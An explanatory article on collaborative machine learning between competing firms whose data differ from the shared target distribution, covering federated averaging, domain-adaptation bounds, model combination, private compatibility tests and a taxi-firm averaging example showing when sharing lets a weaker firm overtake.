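# When firms' training data differ from the data they are judged on: why a firm that collaborates can out-perform one that trains alone

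## Local data, target data and ways of sharing

Collaborative machine learning methods let several participants train models on more data than any of them holds alone. In most of these methods, each participant keeps its own data and shares model updates or other results of local computation. The participants may be hospitals, banks or owners of mobile phones. They may also be competitors in the same market, the case studied in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024).

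Werner and colleagues use two makers of self-driving cars as their motivating example. One company has a lot of urban driving data and very little rural data, and the other has the opposite. Both sell cars that must drive everywhere. If the two combined their models, their customers would get safer cars, but each company might lose its advantage over the other. They also argue that if only the company with the better model shares, the other will overtake it, because the other will learn from both kinds of road while the company that shares still learns from one.

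### Distributions and mismatch

A model here is a program that takes an input, such as a camera image, and predicts an answer, such as "pedestrian ahead". Training adjusts its internal numbers, called *weights*, to lower the *loss*, a score of how wrong the predictions are. A *distribution* specifies how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs.

A firm's *local distribution* is the distribution its training data come from. The *target distribution* is the one on which customers or examiners judge the models. Any difference between the two is a *mismatch*. Let A and B be the local distributions of two firms, T the target distribution, and err(h, T) the average loss of a model h on examples from T. An *isolated firm* with local distribution A trains only on its own data, so it can measure and reduce err(h, A), but its customers experience err(h, T). A low err(h, A) guarantees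 a low err(h, T) only if A and T are sufficiently alike.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, gives the standard list of mismatches. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs differ but the right answer for a given input stays the same. For example, people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. Under *label skew*, the answers differ in frequency. Kangaroos live only in Australia or in zoos, so a photo collection from elsewhere will contain hardly any. Under *concept shift*, the same input has different correct answers for different parties. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) gives the example of hospitals with different standards for diagnosing hypertension, where the same blood pressure reading can lead to different diagnoses.

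Researchers use these terms differently. Bourgerie and colleagues treat label skew as a form of covariate shift. Here, "concept shift" means only that one input has conflicting answers, but Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, also use it for the reverse case, in which one label goes with different-looking inputs. For example, parked cars have snow on them in winter only in some regions. Li and colleagues also distinguish differences between participants from *drift*, a change in one participant's data over time. A city driving firm that expands into the countryside has drift in this sense, and its mismatch may shrink without any partner.

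Under covariate shift, one model can in principle serve everybody, because there is a single correct rule to learn. Under concept shift, no model can give both hospitals the diagnosis they want from the reading alone. The urban and rural driving data differ mainly by covariate shift, because the roads look different but a car should brake for a child running into either. Data from a country that drives on the left would introduce concept shift, unless the input also identified the country.

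### A shared target or an own target

In the driving example, both companies have the same target. Werner and colleagues describe it as a variety of locations, traffic situations and times of day, and assume that consumers care about performance on that whole range. This is a *shared target*. Much of the literature on collaborative training instead aims to give each participant a model that works on that participant's own kind of data, an *own target*. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) describes a participant training alone in this setting as having data that match what the model will meet in use, but too few of them. More local data would help. With a shared target, more local data can still leave part of the error in place, for reasons explained by learning theory.

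*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes an extreme case in which each participant has examples of only one label. Each participant can then build a model that always predicts that label and is perfect on its own data. If the shared target data had ten equally common labels, that model would be right one time in ten.

Real measurements show the same divergence, though less starkly. In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise eight activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, from the motion sensors of fifteen people. On each person's test data, a model trained only on that person's data was more accurate than one trained on everyone's data together. They then removed one activity from each person's data and retrained the models. Every model trained on one person's data scored zero on the activity missing from its training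 data.

Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, took three methods that adapt a jointly trained model to each participant, and made the label skew between participants more severe. Accuracy on the participants' own data rose, but the same models became less accurate on a test set with all classes in equal numbers. The rise is less impressive than it sounds, because a participant with only a few common classes has an easier test. According to Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, average accuracy on participants' own data is nonetheless the prevailing measure in this line of research. A study that uses only that measure cannot show whether one firm would overtake another on a shared target, so it is necessary to check, for every result, whose data the researchers used to test each model.

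A shared target is often defined as a mixture of the participants' distributions. For two firms, this is T = λA + (1 − λ)B, where λ is the share of target cases that resemble firm A's data. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) treats the shares as unknown and points out that ordinary federated training implicitly sets them in proportion to dataset size. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also judges its model on a mixture with unknown shares. Werner and colleagues give their two firms equal shares.

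Firms have *complementary data* when each dataset misses part of the target and the datasets together cover it. This is a stronger condition than having different data. A company with recordings from Boston and another with recordings from Chicago have different data, but if neither has driven on a country lane, their pooled data will not include one either. Werner and colleagues assume the strongest version, in which the combined data follow the target distribution. They approximate this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each firm gets 1,000 images, with the digits 0 to 5 making up 80% of one firm's set and 20% of the other's, and both firms' models are tested on the same ordinary test set. The match is only approximate, since 0 to 5 make up half of the combined images and about 60% of a set in which all ten digits are equally common. Each firm's gap is also only partial,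 because it has examples from both groups of digits but few from one of them.

### What can pass between firms

The simplest way to share is to hand over the raw data, so that the receiving firm can train on its own examples and its partner's together. Privacy law, cost and commercial caution often rule this out, so in most methods firms send something derived from the data instead.

In the method of Werner and colleagues, the receiving firm sends its current weights to the partner, which runs the model on its own data and returns the loss or the *gradient*, a list that shows how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The receiving firm combines this gradient with the one from its own data, moves its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats the process. This permits *one-way sharing*, in which one firm gives information and the other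 only receives it. The method requires trust because the partner sees the model it is helping to improve. Werner and colleagues assume that both firms are honest.

A partner can also send the weights of its own model. The receiving firm may use them as a starting point for further training, or average them with its own if the two models have the same design. *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers these options and also synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that keep useful features of the real ones. Synthetic examples that preserve more of the real data help the receiver more, but may also reveal more. Gradients and weights can reveal training data too. Bourgerie and colleagues list attacks that recover training images from gradients, in some cases down to the pixel.

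Finally, firms can exchange predictions. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical round. Each participant trains on its private data and then runs its model on a public set of unlabelled examples. A server combines the predictions and sends them back, and the participants train on the public examples using the combined predictions as labels. Their models can have different designs, as long as they predict the same classes. The messages are small because their size depends on the number of public examples and classes, not the number of weights. But everyone needs access to a suitable public set, and *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) notes that there may be none for specialised tasks such as diagnosing rare diseases.

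A participant that has never seen a class will still make a prediction for it, as the city company would for a farm track, but that prediction is a guess. Kovalchuk and colleagues show that if the server gives such guesses the same weight as informed predictions, it spoils the material that the other participants learn from.

### Federated learning and FedAvg

*Federated learning* means training one model across several parties that exchange model updates instead of raw data. The name comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who worked at Google and had mobile phones in mind. Their method, *FedAvg* (short for federated averaging), remains the usual baseline. It works in rounds:

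1. A central server chooses starting weights for a common model.
2. The server picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current weights.
3. Each of these participants trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps, and arrives at slightly different weights.
4. The participants send their new weights to the server and keep their data.
5. The server averages the weights, counting each participant in proportion to its number of examples, and begins the next round from the average.

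If two firms hold n₁ and n₂ examples and return the weights w₁ and w₂, the server sets the new common weights to (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂). If each firm takes only one step on its full dataset before the server averages, the result is the same as averaging their gradients. Longer local training reduces communication, which was the main constraint on phones.

The common starting point in each round is important. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. Both sets of images came from the same distribution, so the experiment shows that averaging can help when data are scarce but does not test mismatched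 data. When the distributions differ, local training moves each copy of the model towards weights that suit its owner. Researchers call this *client drift*, and Freire and colleagues describe how it can make the common model learn slowly or settle at a performance well below what training on pooled data would achieve.

Weighting firms by the size of their datasets can matter too. If the urban company has ten times as many examples as the rural one, FedAvg will in effect train for a world in which ten elevenths of driving takes place in town, which may be far from the target.

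All participants in FedAvg receive the same model. Werner and colleagues equate FedAvg with their "complete collaboration", in which both firms end up with equal quality, so neither overtakes the other. One firm can overtake the other only if just one of them benefits from the exchange.

### The overtaking claim

A firm can be stronger at the start, meaning that its model does better on the target before any exchange, or stronger at the end because of what it has received. *Overtaking* happens when a firm that is weaker at the start becomes stronger at the end. In the setting of Werner and colleagues, the early lead may come simply from greater training resources. In their MNIST test, both firms have the same number of images, and the leader's advantage is ten initial passes of training over its data.

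A hypothetical example shows how sharing can put the weaker company ahead. Suppose half of all target cases are urban and half are rural. The urban company's model fails on 2% of urban cases and 20% of rural ones, or 11% overall. The rural company's model fails on 30% of urban cases and 6% of rural ones, or 18% overall. The urban company then shares with the rural company, whose failure rate drops to 5% on urban cases and stays at 6% on rural ones, or 5.5% overall. Even if the urban company eliminated its urban failures, it would still fail on 10% of all cases unless it also improved on rural ones.

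Werner and colleagues make the argument in a few sentences and illustrate it with the MNIST test. Their formal results concern other matters, chiefly the revenue of two firms that compete on quality and price. Spelled out, the argument rests on five premises:

1. Customers or examiners judge all the firms on one target distribution.
2. The isolated firm's own data do not cover that target.
3. The partner's data supply what the receiving firm's data lack, and the two firms' data agree on the correct answers.
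4. The receiving firm can use the partner's information without losing what it already knew. In the example, its rural failures must stay near 6%.
5. The isolated firm cannot get the missing coverage elsewhere, for instance by buying rural recordings or sending its own cars into the countryside.

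## Learning theory: the error that more local data does not remove

When a target mixes the distributions of two firms, a model's error on the target is the weighted average of its errors on the two parts. If a share λ of target cases comes from firm A's distribution and the rest from firm B's, then for any model h

err(h, T) = λ · err(h, A) + (1 − λ) · err(h, B).

This equality is exact. More local data can lower err(h, A), but they provide no evidence about err(h, B) where B's cases look unlike anything in A. For example, two models could agree on every urban recording but disagree on every farm track, and a firm could not use urban data to tell which model is better. A firm's *error floor* is the part of its target error that remains however much local data it adds.

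The table gives an invented example with a half-and-half target. It matches the earlier driving example, except that the rural company makes fewer urban errors both before and after the exchange.

| | Urban cases | Rural cases | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban company, isolated | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Rural company, before the exchange | 25% | 6% | 15.5% |
| Rural company, after learning from the urban company | 3% | 6% | 4.5% |
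| Urban company with perfect urban driving | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If the rural company's rural failure rate stays at 6%, it can outperform even a driver that never fails in town by getting its own urban failure rate below 14%, so it does not need to match its partner's urban performance.

With these error rates, the rural company overtakes the urban one only if between about 38% and 93% of target cases are urban. Below that range, the rural company is already ahead before the exchange, and above it, the urban company stays ahead despite its rural failures.

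The 20% rural failure rate is an assumption. A real urban company would learn something in town that also helps in the country, since pedestrians and other cars look much the same in both. Researchers use learning theory to try to estimate how much carries over.

### Bounds on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result for models that choose between two answers. Let H be the set of models that a firm's training method can choose from. Then every h in H satisfies

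err(h, T) ≤ err(h, A) + ½ d(A, T) + J(A, T).

- err(h, A) is the model's error on the firm's own distribution.
- d(A, T) is the *divergence* between the inputs of A and T. To find ½ d(A, T), take any two models in H and compare how often they disagree on A with how often they disagree on T. The largest gap over all such pairs is ½ d(A, T).
- J(A, T) is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of errors on A and T that any single model in H can reach.

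The proof compares h with the model h\* that reaches the joint error. On T, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on T at most ½ d(A, T) more often than on A, and on A they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and the ½ d(A, T) term gives the bound. When a firm estimates the divergence from a finite sample, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the sample grows.

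A firm can estimate the divergence without labels. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, explain that the divergence essentially measures how well a classifier can tell the two sets of inputs apart. The urban company could therefore film some country roads and train a classifier to separate that footage from its own. The joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a firm with enough labelled target data to measure it would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues survey contain a term that a firm cannot estimate.

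The bound can be very loose. Suppose H is flexible enough to contain two models that agree on every urban case and disagree on every rural one. If the target is half urban and half rural, ½ d(A, T) is 50%, and the bound for the urban company is 2% + 50% plus the joint error. Its actual error in the example is 11%. Ben-David and colleagues say that their datasets were much too small for the bound to give meaningful numbers. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2018) describes an alternative that limits how far a model falls short of the best target model. In some cases the error term in the original bound is three times as high as in this alternative.

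Even tight upper bounds on error cannot prove that one firm overtakes another, because the firm with the smaller upper bound may still have the higher error. A proof would need an upper bound on the receiving firm's error and a lower bound on the isolated firm's error, and these bounds are all upper bounds.

A simple argument gives a minimum error, but only for the worst case. Suppose that urban and rural inputs do not overlap and that each input has one of two possible answers. Any set of rural answers and its exact reverse are then equally consistent with the urban data. A model's rural error rates under the two sets add up to 100%, so under at least one of them it gets at least half of the rural cases wrong. If the target is half urban and half rural, that is a quarter of all cases, so urban data alone cannot guarantee an error below 25%. A real urban company may do much better, because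 real rural answers are not chosen to make its model fail. Finding out whether it would lose its lead requires testing both models on the target.

### Training on a weighted mix

Ben-David and colleagues also consider a learner with labelled examples from both A and T. It minimises α times its error on the target examples plus (1 − α) times its error on the examples from A. The resulting model ĥ satisfies, with high probability,

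err(ĥ, T) ≤ (lowest target error in H) + S + 2(1 − α)(½ d(A, T) + J(A, T)).

S is a sampling term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. This expression omits the sampling error in the estimated divergence. If α stays below 1, the last term remains no matter how many examples from A the learner adds. Setting α to 1 removes that term, but the learner then has only its target examples.

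The best α depends on how many examples the learner has from each distribution. For a model with about 1,600 parameters and a total divergence of 0.715, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that a learner with more than about 3,130 target examples should ignore the other source, even if that source is unlimited. A firm with enough data from its target distribution may therefore gain nothing by adding data from another.

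They tested this on Amazon product reviews, training classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Clothing reviews were the target, and the other data came from reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Classifiers that used data from more distant categories made more errors on clothing reviews. The α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low test error, so the bound was a useful guide to weighting the data, although its numerical value was not useful in itself.

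In the driving example, the two companies have a sample of the whole target only when they combine their data. For several sources, Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound that compares the target with a weighted mixture of the sources. If the weights match the target shares, the divergence is zero, but the sampling term grows when the datasets differ in size. Suppose the urban company has ten times as many examples as its partner and the target is half urban. Giving each dataset half the weight makes the sampling term about 1.7 times as large as weighting every example equally would, as if the pool had shrunk to a third of its size. Giving each dataset half the weight may still be better, because weighting every example equally would leave the training mixture far from the target.

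### When the error floor disappears

Suppose a car's stopping distance is exactly proportional to the square of its speed. A firm that knows this rule can work out the constant from measurements taken only in town, then predict the stopping distance on a fast country road. Local data are enough here, even though they include no country-road speeds, because the constant is the only thing the firm doesn't know.

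Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version. A model is *well specified* if some setting of its parameters gives the true relation between inputs and answers. Under covariate shift, where that relation is the same everywhere, ordinary training on n local examples then approaches the best possible target loss. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the remaining gap is at most

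Tr(I_T I_A⁻¹) / n.

Here I_A and I_T are *Fisher information* matrices, which measure how precisely examples from A and from T determine the parameters, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The stopping example has only one parameter, and if the firm measures at 50 km/h while customers drive at 100 km/h, the ratio of the two information values is 16, assuming equally noisy measurements at both speeds. The firm therefore needs 16 times as many measurements as a rival that tests at 100 km/h to reach the same accuracy, but it has no error floor. Ge and colleagues also show that no method can improve on ordinary training by more than a constant factor in this setting.

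The result holds only if the local data determine every parameter. If some of a vision model's weights matter only for recognising tractors and no urban image contains a tractor, I_A has no inverse and the guarantee is lost. Ge and colleagues suggest that today's very large models are "approximately" well specified because they can express almost any relation. But such a model can also express many wrong rules for farm tracks that fit the urban data as well as the right one does.

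If a model is *misspecified*, meaning it cannot express the true relation, some error can remain however much local data a firm adds, even if those data cover every case the firm is judged on. Suppose a firm fits a straight line to the curve of stopping distance against speed. The line that fits best at low speeds differs from the one that fits best at high speeds. If most of the firm's measurements are at low speeds, adding more in the same proportions brings it closer to the best line for that mix of speeds, which is the wrong line if the firm is judged on a different mix.

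*Importance weighting* can correct this. The firm multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = T(x) / A(x),

the frequency of input x in the target divided by its frequency in the firm's data. If 90% of a firm's examples are urban and the target is half urban, each urban example gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rural one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average loss on the firm's own data is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target.

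*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies importance weighting in kernel ridge regression, a flexible method of fitting curves. As the training data grow, the unweighted curve approaches the best available approximation for the training distribution, while a curve fitted with the correct weights approaches the best one for the target distribution. If the model can represent the true relationship, the two approximations are the same and the weights are unnecessary.

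The evidence for neural networks is less clear. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton (2019) in which weighting affected a network early in training but made little difference once the network had separated the two classes. This is probably because weighting changes which errors training prioritizes, and a network that classifies every training example correctly has no errors left to prioritize.

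Weighting cannot supply examples that the firm does not have. If only ten of a thousand training images are rural, each gets a weight of 50, and together they carry half the total weight. The estimate is still unbiased but depends heavily on those ten images. With no rural examples, the formula divides by zero. Gogolashvili and colleagues therefore assume that the training distribution covers every kind of input in the target.

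In Werner and colleagues' digit experiment, each firm has few images from one group of digits, which is a milder problem than having none. Either firm could have given those images more weight, and more local data would have included more of them.

A firm may also start from a model that someone else has trained on broad data, including country roads. This *pretraining* may lower or remove the error floor, because the initial weights already provide the missing coverage. Such a firm is not strictly isolated, so the overtaking argument's premise that the firm cannot get this coverage elsewhere no longer holds.

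### Combining models by the density of their training data

A firm that receives its partner's finished model could average the two models' predictions. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, gives an example showing that this can perform very badly. There are only two possible inputs, a and b, with correct answers 1 and 0. One firm has seen only a and its model always answers 1, while the other has seen only b and its model always answers 0. Each model is perfect on its own firm's data.

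Now suppose the target contains a and b equally often. A fixed average of the two models that gives weight z to the one that always answers 1 outputs z for both inputs. It is off by 1 − z on a and by z on b, so its mean error is ½ for every z.

Mansour and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the input. If D_A(x) and D_B(x) are the frequencies of input x in the two firms' data, the combined prediction is

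h(x) = [λ D_A(x) h_A(x) + (1 − λ) D_B(x) h_B(x)] / [λ D_A(x) + (1 − λ) D_B(x)].

The combination gives each model the most weight on inputs that were common in its own training data. In the example with two inputs, it uses the first firm's model on a and the second firm's on b, and makes no errors. If the target is a mixture of the firms' distributions with known shares, the combination's loss is at most the average of the models' losses on their own distributions, weighted by those shares. The bound holds because the denominator in the weights is the frequency of x in the target, which cancels when one averages over target cases. The proof assumes a convex loss, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the losses.

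For the driving companies, the method would use the urban company's model in town, where it fails on 2% of cases, and the rural company's model in the country, where it fails on 6%. If the two kinds of road are easy to tell apart, the combination fails on 4% of the target, slightly better than the receiving firm's 4.5% in the table. Neither company has to retrain its model. Either company gets this advantage if it receives the other's model and keeps its own private.

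Often nobody knows the target shares in advance. Mansour and colleagues prove that some density-weighted rule works for every possible mixture, with a loss only slightly above that of the worse model on its own data. In the driving example, the rule's loss would be about 6%. As *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) points out, their proof gives no method for finding the rule. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) then gave a practical algorithm, which found the weights for one problem in a few seconds on a single processor.

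*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extends the guarantee to targets that are not exact mixtures of the firms' distributions. The *Rényi divergence* is a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. The strictest depends on the largest ratio between the two distributions' frequencies for any input. If no input is more than r times as common in the target as in the closest mixture of the firms' distributions, a density-weighted combination of their models has a loss of at most r times the highest loss that any firm's model has on that firm's own data.

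One of their experiments closely fits the case of complementary data. They generated four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, and gave one label to two diagonally opposite quadrants and another to the remaining two. They trained two classifiers on three clusters each, leaving out a different cluster each time. The test data contained all four clusters in equal proportion. Each classifier used a straight line to separate the labels and misclassified every point in at least one quadrant. The density-weighted combination avoided this by relying in each quadrant on a classifier trained there. No mixture of the two training distributions matches the target exactly, but an equal mixture comes close, since the target density is at most 1.5 times the mixture density.

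A similar test used Amazon reviews. Two models each trained on three of four product categories, and the test data covered all four. The combination again had a lower error than either model. In another test, the target consisted of two categories that neither model had trained on, and the combination could still do significantly better than both. Combining models can therefore help on unfamiliar data, but the theory guarantees little there. If the target contains inputs that neither firm ever sees, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

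The method also needs the density of each firm's inputs, which the firms must estimate. Mansour and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as these estimates get worse. For the reviews, they used simple statistical models of word sequences, but estimating how common a given camera image is would be much harder.

### Joint error as a condition for collaboration

All these methods can fail if the two firms' data disagree about the right answers. The joint error, J(A, B), measures how serious this disagreement is. It is the lowest value of err(h, A) + err(h, B) that any single model h of the chosen kind can reach, where err(h, A) is the model's error rate on firm A's data. If the target data are half A's and half B's, a model's error rate is the average of err(h, A) and err(h, B), so even the best model gets a fraction J(A, B)/2 of cases wrong.

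Suppose both firms see the same kinds of input but give opposite answers on 10% of them. Any model must be wrong for one firm or the other on each of those inputs, so the joint error is at least 10%, and the error on the half-and-half target is at least 5%. More data from either firm would not lower these minimums. Germain and colleagues conclude more generally that if no single model does well on both distributions, a learner cannot adapt from one to the other.

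The joint error depends on the models and the inputs as well as on the firms. A straight-line classifier may be unable to fit both of two datasets that a more flexible model fits easily. Adding an input can also remove a conflict between datasets. For example, data from places that drive on the left may conflict with data from places that drive on the right until the country is included as an input. For product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treated the joint error as negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for saucepans.

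One model can serve both distributions well only if the joint error is low. When it is low, a learner without target labels still has to find that model, and Germain and colleagues note that this can be impossible even under strong assumptions.

### Testing compatibility without revealing the data

Neither firm can calculate the joint error from its own data. The firms may therefore have to exchange data before they know whether collaborating is worthwhile. *Should We Combine Our Data?* (Haghifam, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies how two parties can test whether their data are compatible while protecting individual records.

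The quantity opt is the smallest number of mistakes that any classifier of an agreed kind makes on the two datasets together. It corresponds to the joint error, but is calculated from actual records. The test must accept the collaboration when opt is 0 and reject it when opt is at least t, with a probability of at least 90% in each case. When opt is between 0 and t, the test may give either answer. The threshold t is the *resolution* of the test, and a smaller t lets the parties detect smaller conflicts.

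In one example, a screening clinic and a diagnostic centre want to predict which patients need further tests. In the simplest version, the clinic has records only of patients it did not refer, and the centre has records only of patients who were referred. Each can fit its own data perfectly with a model that always gives the same answer, but such a model is useless for the wider population. Whether one useful classifier fits both datasets depends on how the datasets relate to each other. In another example, two organisations want to combine their labelled emails, but the labels may contradict each other because one organisation counts unwanted advertising as spam and the other counts only fraud.

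The privacy condition is *differential privacy*, which means that changing one record can change the probability of anything the other party sees by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If both parties trusted an outsider with their data, the outsider could calculate opt, add random noise and announce the result with a resolution of around 1/ε for any kind of classifier. Without a trusted outsider, each party must add noise to its own messages, and the resolution gets worse.

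Haghifam and colleagues first consider *thresholds*, classifiers that answer "yes" when a single measurement reaches a cut-off. In the case of the clinic and the centre, their method works as follows:

1. The clinic keeps its highest t/2 measurements and the centre its lowest t/2.
2. If one cut-off fits all the records, the clinic's selected values all lie below the centre's. If every cut-off makes at least t mistakes, they all lie above.
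3. The parties write the values as binary numbers and search for the digit at which enough of the two groups separate. They exchange only noisy counts.
4. A final noisy comparison shows which group is lower.

If there are m possible values, each has about log m binary digits, and a search that halves the range of digits at each step needs about log log m steps. For 2⁶⁴ possible values, that is about six steps for 64 digits. The resolution is about (log log m)/ε, apart from a smaller logarithmic factor, and provably no method can do substantially better. The parties must exchange messages back and forth to achieve this, because a method in which only one party sends a message has a resolution of at least about (log m)/ε.

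Results are much weaker for *halfspaces*, which add up d weighted features and answer according to whether the sum is positive. The main method has a resolution of roughly d³(log m)/ε, and for some sets of possible inputs, no method can do better than about d log(m/d)/ε. With d = 100 yes-or-no features, m = 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and ε = 1, the main method's resolution is on the order of 100 million mistakes, ignoring constants. Another method, meant for smaller datasets, has each party release synthetic data. For two firms with a million records each, the same calculation gives it a resolution of about 215,000 mistakes, or 11% of all the records, so the firms could miss a serious conflict.

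Haghifam and colleagues note that two parties can get around these limits by using cryptographic secure computation to imitate the trusted outsider, which recovers a resolution of around 1/ε. The privacy guarantee then depends on the assumption that an attacker cannot solve certain computational problems.

A positive result shows only that the datasets are compatible. Two firms with identical data would pass, although neither could fill a gap in the other's coverage. Ordinary labelling mistakes could make opt greater than 0 for firms that would gain a great deal from each other, and the test is then not guaranteed to accept them. Because opt counts mistakes on the firms' own records, a low value predicts good performance on the target only if those records, taken together, represent the target.

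## Statistical models: when differences between firms raise or lower the value of a partner

Upper bounds from learning theory are not enough to determine whether one firm overtakes another, but both firms' errors can be calculated exactly in a simple enough problem, such as estimating an average.

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) uses the example of two taxi firms that need to know how long a one-kilometre ride takes so that they can schedule drivers. Suppose one firm works in the north of a city and has timed n₁ = 1,000 rides, while the other works in the south and has timed n₂ = 100. In each area, ride times have a true average and a variance of 1 (in minutes squared). The two true averages differ by d minutes. Each firm's model is a single number, its estimate of the average ride time.

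### A shared target: the midpoint

Suppose both firms must now serve the whole city, with half of all rides in each area. The average ride time for the city is the midpoint between the two local averages, so it lies d/2 from each. The *squared error* of an estimate is the expected square of its distance from this target.

If the northern firm stays isolated, its squared error is

1/n₁ + d²/4.

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the firm records more ride times. The term d²/4 is the firm's error floor. The southern firm has the same floor but more sampling error, so with d = 1 its error is 0.260, slightly higher than the northern firm's 0.251.

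The northern firm then tells the southern firm its sample average and learns nothing in return. The southern firm takes the plain average of the two numbers. The expected value of the result is the midpoint, whatever d is, so only sampling error remains:

(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/4 = 0.00275.

The southern firm has overtaken its partner, and its error is now about 91 times smaller.

With equal weights, overtaking happens when (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/4 is less than 1/n₁ + d²/4, which simplifies to

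d² > 1/n₂ − 3/n₁.

Here the right-hand side is 0.007, so d must be above about 0.084 minutes (five seconds). If the southern firm had more than a third as many rides as its partner, the right-hand side would be negative and the southern firm would overtake at any d.

For smaller differences, equal weights give the southern firm's 100 rides too much influence. If the southern firm instead gives its own average a weight w and its partner's a weight 1 − w, its error is

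w²/n₂ + (1 − w)²/n₁ + (w − ½)²d².

The best weight is w = (1/n₁ + d²/2) / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + d²). When d = 0, this is 1/11, which is equivalent to pooling all 1,100 rides. The southern firm's error is then 1/1,100, against 1/1,000 for the northern firm, so the southern firm can overtake even without any mismatch. A weight of zero would give it the same error as the northern firm, and the best weight is always above zero, so a southern firm that knew d could always overtake.

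Mismatch makes the lead large and lasting. The northern firm can catch up by timing another 100 rides when d = 0, but when d = 1 its error stays at or above 0.25 however many more northern rides it times. If the southern firm keeps the plain average it has already calculated, the northern firm can never catch up by timing more northern rides once d²/4 is at least 0.00275, which means d is at least about 0.105.

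The receiving firm also has to weight the information to suit the target. If the southern firm weighted the averages by the number of rides, as FedAvg would, its error at d = 1 would be 0.168. This is lower than the isolated firm's 0.251 but about 60 times the error of the plain average. If 90% of the city's rides were in the north, the northern firm's error would be only 0.011, while a southern firm that took the plain average would have a much larger error of 0.163. Weights of 0.9 for the north and 0.1 for the south would reduce the southern firm's error to 0.00091.

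The 91-fold difference is in the error of the estimated average. The errors differ much less when the firms use these estimates to forecast individual rides. Ride times have a variance of 1 within each area, and the difference between the areas adds d²/4, so any single forecast for the whole city has an expected squared error of at least 1.25 when d = 1. The expected squared error is 1.501 for the isolated firm and 1.253 for the receiving firm, or 17% less. A receiving firm that knew where each ride took place could reduce this to about 1.006 by using each firm's average in that firm's own area.

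### Own targets: the same averaging harms both firms

Now suppose each firm stays in its own area and needs to know only the average there. An isolated firm then has no error floor. Its only error is sampling error, which is 0.001 for the northern firm and 0.01 for the southern one.

If both firms adopt the plain average of their two estimates, each has an error of

(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/4 + d²/4,

which is about 0.253 when d = 1. This is some 250 times the northern firm's original error and 25 times the southern firm's.

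| Difference d (minutes) | Shared target: northern firm alone | Shared target: southern firm after averaging | Own target: northern firm alone | Own target: southern firm alone | Own target: either firm after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | 0.00275 | 0.00100 | 0.01000 | 0.00275 |
| 0.1 | 0.00350 | 0.00275 | 0.00100 | 0.01000 | 0.00525 |
| 1 | 0.25100 | 0.00275 | 0.00100 | 0.01000 | 0.25275 |

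The data and the averaging are the same in both cases, but the term d²/4 is part of the error of a firm that trains alone when the target is shared, and part of the error of a firm that averages when each firm has its own target. A larger difference between the firms therefore makes a partner more valuable with a shared target and more harmful with separate ones. A finding that firms with very different data should train alone may be correct for separate targets and wrong for a shared one.

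A firm with an own target can limit the harm by giving its partner less weight. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, work out the best weight for two parties that estimate averages from data of any kind. Let e₀ be the squared error of the firm's own estimate, and e₁ the squared error of its partner's estimate when used for the firm's own target. The best weight on the partner's estimate is

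α\* = e₀ / (e₀ + e₁),

and it reduces the firm's error by exactly the fraction α\*. As long as the firm's own estimate has some sampling error, α\* is above zero, so a little averaging always helps. A weight of more than 2α\* does harm.

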